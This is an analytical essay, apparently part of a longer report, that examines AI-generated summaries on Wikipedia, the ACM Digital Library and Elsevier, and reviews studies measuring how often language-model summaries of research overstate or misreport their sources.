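The Wikimedia Foundation's *[Analysis] Analyze summarization experiment* gives the results from the browser extension. The box appeared on 10,198 page views, and readers opened it 825 times (8.09%). Of the 101 answers readers gave when asked whether the summary was useful, 75.2% were "yes". The Foundation decided to continue because of these results, and set a target of more than 4% for the mobile trial.

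The figures show some interest, but people who install an extension to try new features are not typical readers, and they answered after only about one opening in eight. A "yes" also doesn't show that the summary was accurate, since readers who haven't checked it against the article can find a false statement useful. The mobile trial was to use the same summaries. The project page describes them as "evaluated" in the extension, but the published evaluation counted clicks and votes rather than errors.

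The spring experiment came closer to testing the editors' fears for the site's reputation. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *[FY25-WE.3.1.12] Simple summaries on Mobile and Desktop Web*, participants saw good summaries, bad summaries or none, each with one easier and one harder article. They answered questions about their trust in Wikipedia before and after. If bad summaries lowered that trust, the fears would have some support. If trust was the same after good and bad summaries, the reputation might be safe, but readers might also have missed the faults.

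The researchers gave a report to the team developing the feature, but the public record of the study contains no results. The summaries were meant to help people understand articles better, but none of the published figures show whether they did.

### Five sentences about dopamine

On 3 June, an editor who signs as CMD compared the dopamine summary with the article and posted the result on the Village pump.

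| Statement in the summary | What CMD found in the article |
|---|---|
| Dopamine carries signals between brain cells | The same statement |
| It plays a vital role in emotion, motivation and movement | The word "emotion" only in the titles of references |
| The brain releases it when we enjoy something, creating a sense of pleasure | A passage calling this the popular view, which pharmacologists no longer hold |
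| It helps us focus and influences our thoughts | Nothing about focus or influencing thoughts |
| Imbalances are associated with depression and Parkinson's disease | One passing mention of depression |

CMD concluded that the article supported one sentence out of five. The count is strict, because the other sentences were partly right and the main complaint about the last was that it chose a minor example. The sentence about pleasure contains the most serious error, because it repeats a misconception that the article corrects. Zahraei and colleagues measured the same tendency in models summarising documents that contradicted their training.

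The "unverified" tag covered all five sentences equally. Links like those in Traceable Text would have been more helpful, because the sentence about pleasure would have had either no link or a link to the passage that contradicts it.

Another editor suggested that the Foundation had chosen a weak model. That editor said that every point in a paragraph on dopamine by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in the article's introduction. But the main author of the Genghis Khan article then asked Gemini to summarise it and counted two inaccuracies in 162 words. These are single attempts with models that have since been overtaken, so they are little evidence of how accurate such summaries would be now.

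### The case for trying

Many editors objected that Wikipedia articles already have a summary, the introduction. But introductions are often hard to read. Femke, an editor who sympathised with the aim, thought technical articles usually become more difficult as they go through Wikipedia's quality reviews. Readers who give up on an article may turn to a chatbot. Matma Rex argued that Wikipedia would do better to have its own summaries, with warnings and the power to correct or hide bad ones, than to leave the job to companies that editors can't influence.

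WhatamIdoing, an editor who would not personally use the feature, said that readers usually spend less than ten seconds on a page and open a source on only one in 300 page views. Five plain, accurate sentences could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise read two difficult ones and leave.

The trial was also cautious. It was a two-week test, readers had to opt in, and the summaries stayed closed until someone opened them. One supporter of experiments questioned the long-term future of a project that couldn't tolerate such a test.

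The weakest part of the Foundation's case was moderation. Editors had no procedure yet for checking the summaries, although the Foundation's announcement described them as "editor moderated" and heise online reported that people would check them all. The survey that started on 3 June was supposed to help design a procedure, but the trial would have shown readers unchecked summaries. Femke opposed the trial for this reason, despite supporting its goal.

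### What a badge could answer

A clear label might have been enough to keep readers from mistaking the summary for editors' work, but most of the objections were about other things.

One was the summary's position. Scaledish compared the model to a single editor with known reliability and neutrality problems, whom the Foundation was giving a platform at the top of every article. A badge can warn readers about the text, but they still come to it first. Xu and colleagues found that even a summary headed "AI Overview" was more persuasive at the top of a search page than in the middle. Keeping the box closed probably limited this influence more than the badge did, since readers left the summary unread on about 92% of page views in the extension test. Placing the summary below the introduction would have limited its influence further.

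Editors also didn't want a model to replace wording that many people had negotiated. They sometimes debate an introduction for weeks, and one editor cited a formal discussion about whether the opening sentence of an article on Gaza should use the word "genocide" in Wikipedia's own voice. A model could undo such a compromise by dropping a qualification, even if each remaining statement had a source. The label "unverified" suggests that the facts need checking, but the problem in this case is that nobody agreed to the wording. A different label could explain this, but the qualification would still be missing from the summary.

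If editors could rewrite the summary, they might also have to settle the same dispute twice. The Foundation could have avoided much of this by leaving out contentious subjects and starting with technical articles, where plainer language was needed most.

The planned "verified" badge would have required a lot of work. Cryptic, another editor, recalled an earlier project in which software produced short descriptions of articles and volunteers spent years correcting them. If checking a summary took five minutes, checking 10,000 would take 833 hours. Editors would have to recheck a summary whenever its article changed substantially, or it would still be marked "verified" after the text it summarized was gone. Andrew Davidson noted that because Wikipedia doesn't guarantee that its articles are correct, a "verified" summary could seem more reliable than the article it came from.

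A clear label might even worsen the damage to Wikipedia's reputation. Several editors argued that people value Wikipedia because humans still write it. One predicted that thousands would hear about the trial, decide that Wikipedia no longer cared about fact-checking, and never learn that the trial had ended. A prominent AI badge would help readers of the page, but anyone who wanted to show that Wikipedia had changed could also share a screenshot of it.

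No published evidence shows lasting harm to Wikipedia's reputation. But the prediction about how the news would spread was reasonable, because some reports described a trial as running when it had never started. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* called the trial an experiment "that showed users AI-generated summaries", which was true only of the earlier tests.

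### Who spoke for the editors

By the evening of 4 June, about 85 people had joined the discussion. They had chosen to take part, and WhatamIdoing estimated that only 1 in 500 registered editors ever posts on the Village pump pages. A random sample would better show what editors in general thought. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Summaries* shows that its survey went to a 20% sample of logged-in users on English Wikipedia, with French, Spanish and Japanese versions to follow.

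However, editors complained that the survey mostly asked how to manage the summaries and gave them little chance to reject the idea. The final set of questions also reversed the order of the positive and negative answers, and at least one person almost voted for the feature by mistake.

Barkeep49 made a good argument that the discussion still mattered. The feature depended on volunteer moderators, and the people who joined the discussion were probably similar to those who would do that work. Their opposition was strong evidence that the Foundation couldn't count on enough editors to check the summaries, though it doesn't establish what readers wanted.

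### After the pause

The Foundation's product manager for the feature announced the pause and promised not to introduce summaries without involving editors. She also accepted that the Foundation should have opened a proper conversation in March, when a post about the idea had received no replies. Many editors thanked her but asked for a cancellation instead of a pause.

Some editors suggested using AI to help the people who write the introductions. Levivich asked ChatGPT to summarise the article on the 1880 Republican National Convention and compare the result with the short version on Wikipedia's main page. In less than a minute, ChatGPT produced several possible additions, such as the names of the party's factions and the nominee's assassination the following year. An editor could decide which to use and write the new sentences, so readers would still get author-written text. Novem Linguae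 had already objected to an earlier version of this proposal, arguing that checking a model's suggestions properly can take as much effort as writing without them. Another editor proposed simple summaries written entirely by people.

In its research report for the first half of 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation described a framework for evaluating models that write simple summaries, and called the task "an unsolved problem". The Foundation's *Models for text summarization using LLMs* later recorded that this research was complete and that there was "currently no planned work", though the Foundation could reopen it.

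The concern behind the project remains. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Readers/Reader Experiments* explains that chatbots and social media are changing how people look for information, and that Wikipedia can no longer rely on a steady flow of readers. The Foundation's teams have since planned other tests to show newer readers that the site is useful and accessible. The Foundation has also worked on a prototype for semantic search, which matches a question to text by meaning, much as Qlarify does to find relevant passages. This kind of search can take readers to sentences written by editors, without generating new ones.

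In March 2026, the editors of English Wikipedia banned using language models to generate or rewrite article content. They made exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translating articles from other language editions. A tool that only pointed out difficult passages would still comply with the rule, as long as an editor wrote the plainer version.

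## A generated summary in the abstract's place at the ACM Digital Library

In December 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society for computing, showed readers generated summaries of papers in its Digital Library, where it publishes journals and conference papers. The summary appeared first on a paper's page, and readers had to select a tab to see the abstract by the paper's authors. Wikipedia's generated summaries, by contrast, were to stay closed until a reader opened them.

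### Which text the page opened with

Michael Nelson, a member of the library's board, describes in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* (2026) how the library put a generated summary in the abstract's place. He reproduces one paper's page as it looked on 16 December, an example from Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder, whose social media post about the summaries spread widely. Authors complained, and the ACM soon went back to showing the abstract by default. The library now clearly marks the summary as AI-generated and gives the date it was generated.

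Nobody had told the board about the change, and Nelson can't recall any member suggesting it. He calls the default a "terrible idea", but thinks it may have been an oversight by a staff member or an engineer at Atypon, the company that supplies the library's software.

The text below a paper's title and authors is normally the abstract, so readers who see a summary there by default have good reason to think the authors wrote it. They may not be able to tell from its style that it was generated. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers read medical abstracts, some written by ChatGPT, and misclassified a substantial fraction of them, although they found ChatGPT's vaguer and more formulaic.

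The default also largely determines which text people read. In the Wikimedia Foundation's test, readers opened the closed summary on about 8% of page views. If the ACM's readers selected the second tab as rarely, they would have missed the authors' abstract on 920 of every 1,000 visits under the December design. The real number was probably lower, because researchers expect a paper to have an abstract and will look for it. Under the present design, most visitors would miss the summary instead.

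The generation date lets readers see whether a summary predates a change to the paper, which an "AI-generated" label can't do. If the authors correct their paper in March and the summary dates from January, the summary doesn't reflect the correction. An author who has reported a mistake can also see whether the ACM has produced a new version since. But the date doesn't show that anyone checked the text, though a recent one might give that impression.

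### What the authors objected to

Restoring the abstract did not address the complaint that the summaries were wrong. An author, wilbowma, wrote on social media that every summary they had checked contained subtle inaccuracies, which they thought could easily mislead even experts who knew the work. They urged other authors to check their own summaries and report mistakes to the ACM. The post mentions only "several" summaries and doesn't list the errors, so we can't calculate an error rate from it. People whose summaries were accurate also had less reason to post, as Nelson acknowledges about the backlash in general.

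Another critic complained that many of the summaries were longer than the abstracts they displaced. This is plausible, since the University of Latvia Library's *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts* describes summaries of up to 100 words in search results and up to 400 on a paper's own page. Nelson considers 200 words a good target for an abstract. A 400-word summary can still be useful if the extra words explain technical terms, but it won't save time for a researcher who already knows them.

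The same critic objected that the ACM had summarised papers whose licences forbid derivative works. Such a licence lets people copy a work but not distribute adapted versions of it. It is unclear whether a summary counts as an adaptation, because copyright protects an author's wording but not the findings. The ACM may also have separate rights under its agreements with authors. Even if the summaries are lawful, an author who chose that licence probably wanted to stop others from publishing altered versions of the paper.

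Jack Davidson, chair of the library's board, and Wayne Graves, the library's director, explained the ACM's side in an article in March 2026. The society was making its papers free to read and needed another source of income for the website, so it created a paid Premium service that included the summaries. It wanted the summaries to be less technical than abstracts, to help people find papers and decide whether to read them. Davidson and Graves report that many users found the summaries useful, while others worried about their accuracy, their overlap with the abstracts and any use of AI in scholarly publishing.

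In response, the ACM added disclaimers, introduced ways to give feedback and refined how it generated the summaries. Davidson and Graves don't list the return of the abstract among these changes, although it probably did more than the disclaimers to calm authors. They describe AI features as experiments that will change with the community's input, but this argument would be stronger if the ACM had started with the summary in the second tab.

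In its early description of the tool, which wilbowma quotes, the ACM mentioned "regular audits for hallucinations and other errors" and invited readers to report problems. Authors could therefore only ask for a correction, and the ACM decided how to respond.

### Three measurements instead of 51

Authors who depend on a publisher to correct a generated summary can wait weeks, as happened at Elsevier, the largest academic publisher. The case, reported in Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025), involved a paper by Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student, about radioactive particles from British atomic tests in Western Australia. Her team split ten seabed samples into 50 batches and measured an eleventh sample for comparison, making 51 measurements.

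In March 2025, she found that Elsevier had added generated questions and answers below her abstract. According to one answer, the paper was based on three measurements. The model had apparently confused her method with that of an earlier study she cited. She told the magazine that if a paper in her field had analysed only three samples, she "would toss it".

Nobody had notified her about the feature, so she didn't know how long the error had been there. Getting it corrected took several weeks and many messages. Elsevier then deleted the whole section, again without telling her. A colleague who found similar mistakes in a summary of his paper never received a reply from the journal's editorial department.

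Elsevier answered that the questions and answers were part of a short trial with human oversight, that it had clearly marked them as AI-generated, and that links to the sources encouraged users to verify them. The page also kept the author's abstract at the top. This arrangement was better than the ACM's first design, but the page still displayed a serious error for weeks. The links could help only readers who followed them, and a scientist who believed that the study had three measurements had a good reason to close the page instead.

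### Why experts may be the harshest judges

Nelson thinks the authors' anger had a deeper cause than the errors. He borrows the idea of the "uncanny valley", that people like artificial figures more as they become more human, until a close but imperfect likeness repels them. Few authors mind if software assigns keywords to their paper or makes a mistake in its list of references. But writing the abstract is the author's job, so authors tend to read a competing summary with much more hostility. Nelson expects them to find fault with the phrasing even when there is no real error.

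Nelson combines this with what the novelist Michael Crichton called the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, in which people notice the flaws in a news report about their own field but then trust a report about something else. He suspects that researchers treat generated summaries the same way, rejecting those of their own papers but finding summaries of unfamiliar work helpful.

He presents this as a conjecture based on what he saw on social media, and it contains two explanations. Authors may find more errors because they know more, which would make their complaints the best available evidence of the summaries' quality. Or they may mark down even a faultless summary because they resent it, and then the complaints would exaggerate the problem.

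An experiment could test whether knowledge or resentment explains the pattern. Researchers from several fields would each read summaries of their own papers, of other papers in their field and of papers from a distant field. Some summaries would contain planted errors and the rest would have none. Labels would attribute half of each kind to AI and half to a colleague. If knowledge explains the pattern, researchers should find more of the planted errors in summaries of their own papers but object no more than usual to the error-free ones. If resentment explains it, they should also reject correct statements about their own papers, especially when the summary is labeled as AI-written.

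Asking participants only for an overall rating wouldn't be enough. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, experts gave summaries by GPT-5 Deep Research an average score of 8.06 and summaries by human researchers 7.97. But the experts barely agreed with one another (their reliability score was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so we can conclude little about either kind of summary from the near tie. Counting planted errors would give the experiment a standard that doesn't depend on taste.

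If Nelson is right about unfamiliar fields, readers there are lenient partly because they can't see a summary's errors, which are just as numerous. Xu and colleagues found something similar in search results, where one-sided summaries of benefits changed attitudes most among people who knew least about the topic. Readers from outside a field gain the most from a plainer version of a paper but are also the least likely to notice a bad one.

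### Editing by authors and summaries for other readers

Nelson's first proposal to the board was to let people edit the summaries like a wiki page, possibly with editing limited to logged-in authors. He argues that letting authors opt in or out wouldn't solve the problem, because the library has many older papers whose authors nobody can reach. The *Journal of the ACM*, for example, began in 1954. This may be less of a problem for now, since the University of Latvia Library says the summaries cover publications from the past five years.

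The number of papers is a strong argument for involving the authors. Heckel (2026) announced in *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers* that SciSummary had become the library's default provider of summaries. If checking a summary took ten minutes, checking 300,000 would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. Authors checking summaries of their own papers would need only ten minutes per paper, and they already know what the papers contain. Wikipedia's volunteers faced a similar checking workload, but for articles that didn't carry their names.

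Authors can only correct a summary they know about, so the ACM would also have to notify them. After an edit, a line such as "AI-generated, corrected by the authors in May 2026" would show where the text came from and who had taken responsibility for it. Without such a line, readers couldn't tell a summary that the authors had approved from one they had never seen.

Authors are biased editors of their own work, though. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion. Letting authors edit a summary should therefore remove mistakes like the three measurements, but is less likely to remove claims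 that make the paper look better than it is.

Nelson also wants the ACM to drop the single summary, which is about as long and difficult as an abstract. It could instead offer several summaries for different readers, such as school pupils, undergraduates and researchers from other fields. Academics don't usually write for schoolchildren, so a generated summary at that level would have no author-written version to compete with, and readers would expect it to simplify.

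He later learned that bioRxiv, a website for biology preprints, had introduced summaries at several reading levels in late 2023. They appear only on request, and not for every paper. For one preprint with a 219-word abstract, he found an "Expert" summary of 107 words and a "General" one of 88. In a small example of the leniency he describes, he found both easier to understand than the abstract, though he could only guess whether they were good because he knows nothing about the preprint's subject, the study of proteins.

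Writing for a different audience doesn't by itself make a summary more or less accurate. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared generated summaries of clinical trials for three audiences and found that no audience's summaries were consistently more faithful. A simpler version may still be riskier, because a pupil is less able than a researcher to notice that something is missing.

### How often summaries claim too much

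Neither the complaints nor the ACM's statements give an error rate for the library's summaries. The most detailed evidence on summaries of research comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of scientific abstracts and 600 of full medical articles, and looked for conclusions that were broader than the original's. They counted three kinds of change:

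- A result about particular people becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

Some originals already contained such general conclusions. The table shows how common they were in 100 medical abstracts and in the newer models' summaries of those abstracts.

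| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Warning the models against inaccuracies made most of them worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they didn't test this. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the share of general conclusions, and its result only just missed significance (p = 0.064), so we can't rule out a tendency to generalize.

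People who summarise research also exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with those that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

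In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe this odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a general conclusion, their odds would have been 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. Multiplying that by 4.85 gives odds of about 2.08, or 68% of summaries, which is a little more than twice as many.

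The figures also don't show how often a summary was false. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a broader claim, though many scientists would write either. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the author's own wording and didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. That standard is reasonable for a text that replaces an abstract, because readers want to know what the authors were prepared to claim. The *Journal Watch* writers were experts writing for experts, and a university press office might have broadened claims more often.

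All ten models are now out of date. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested newer ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The material ranged from EU legislation to scientific papers. Judges who didn't know who had written each summary ranked the human one above a model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On five-point scales, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence.

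On that evidence, the better models write more smoothly than people but follow the source less closely, which can mislead readers who judge a text by how well it reads. The comparison is less clear for scientific material. When Liu and colleagues checked those summaries only against the source, the human ones scored below the models' average because people had added background from elsewhere. Their scores recovered once the check allowed for outside knowledge.

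Other measurements from 2026 look contradictory, partly because they count different things. For *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists compared 223 generated statements about the contributions of 50 papers with the papers themselves. They judged 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported, slightly better than the 87.5% of Qlarify's expansions that its team found entirely accurate. But each paper had about 4.5 statements. If the faults were independent of one another, the share of papers with at least one imperfect statement would be:

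1 − 0.917^4.5 ≈ 0.32

A publisher could therefore report that over 90% of its generated statements were sound, even though about a third of its authors found something to object to.

*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) assessed whole summaries and got a worse result. Three raters found 5 of 10 summaries of search results correct, 4 partly correct and 1 incorrect. The summaries came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Some of its mistakes were guesses about how a paper related to the user's search, which one rater blamed on the prompt for asking for such a connection. In the clinical trial summaries, the main weakness was unsupported claims. Faithfulness averaged 1.55 on a scale where 3 meant fully faithful, but a single annotator scored those 51 cases, so the average depends on how strict that person was.

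Some results are more favourable. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* found that generated summaries contained about as many errors as those by human annotators, and more often assessed a study's quality. The comparison was exploratory and too small for statistical tests. It shows that the alternative to a generated summary isn't always a careful expert's summary, although for the ACM's papers it was the authors' own abstract.

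### The right paper behind the wrong claim

Peters and Chin-Yee give the example of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial's authors concluded that either of two weekly doses was "superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

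A reader who doubted the summary and opened its source would find the same drug, the same patients, and a report that the drug worked. Nothing in the paper's conclusion contradicts the summary. To see the problem, the reader has to ask what each sentence leaves open, such as what happens after 26 weeks, which is much harder than noticing that 51 has become 3.

A support mark could fail in the same way. Software that compares sentences by meaning would rate these two as very similar because they share nearly all their main terms. Phrase-to-phrase links, like those in Traceable Text, would be more useful. They would show "effective and safe" next to the source wording, so the reader might notice that nothing there corresponds to "safe".

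Broad wording also reads as normal. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generics in science communication* that scientists often write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" without stating how many patients benefit. Laypeople in their study thought such sentences applied more widely than most scientists did, and found them more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A patient could therefore read a promise in a summary that a scientist approved as suitably vague. In the Live Science article *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters said that generalisation can seem helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning".

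Current models still overstate what papers establish, at least in answers to questions. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked GPT-6 and recent Claude models whether anyone had already studied research questions taken from newly accepted papers, which the software kept out of the models' searches. The models often cited an earlier paper as having answered a question completely or in all but one respect, and 34 of these 43 claims were wrong.

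In one case, GPT-6 Sol was asked whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. It replied that earlier work had substantially answered the question. The paper it cited was real and on the right topic, but the study tested other privacy settings and used much more information about each user. Anyone who followed the link would have seen a title that seemed to confirm GPT-6 Sol's answer.

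When Zyskind had the models check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of these 34 wrong claims. In a larger set of questions adapted from published papers, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Before displaying a summary, a publisher could similarly have a model compare each sentence with the full paper to see whether the authors claimed as much. If this check worked as well as Zyskind's did on the larger set, it would catch 87% of the overstatements and wrongly flag 6% of the sound sentences. But Zyskind tested claims about what a paper had already answered, and a missing dose or time limit may be harder to detect.

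Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose that AI tools for scientific literature also report how much information they removed and how easily a reader can recover it. For the dulaglutide summary, a useful report would name the missing conditions and link to the sentence that contains them. A percentage alone would be less helpful, because every summary removes most of the paper and the reader needs to know whether this one omitted the 26 weeks.
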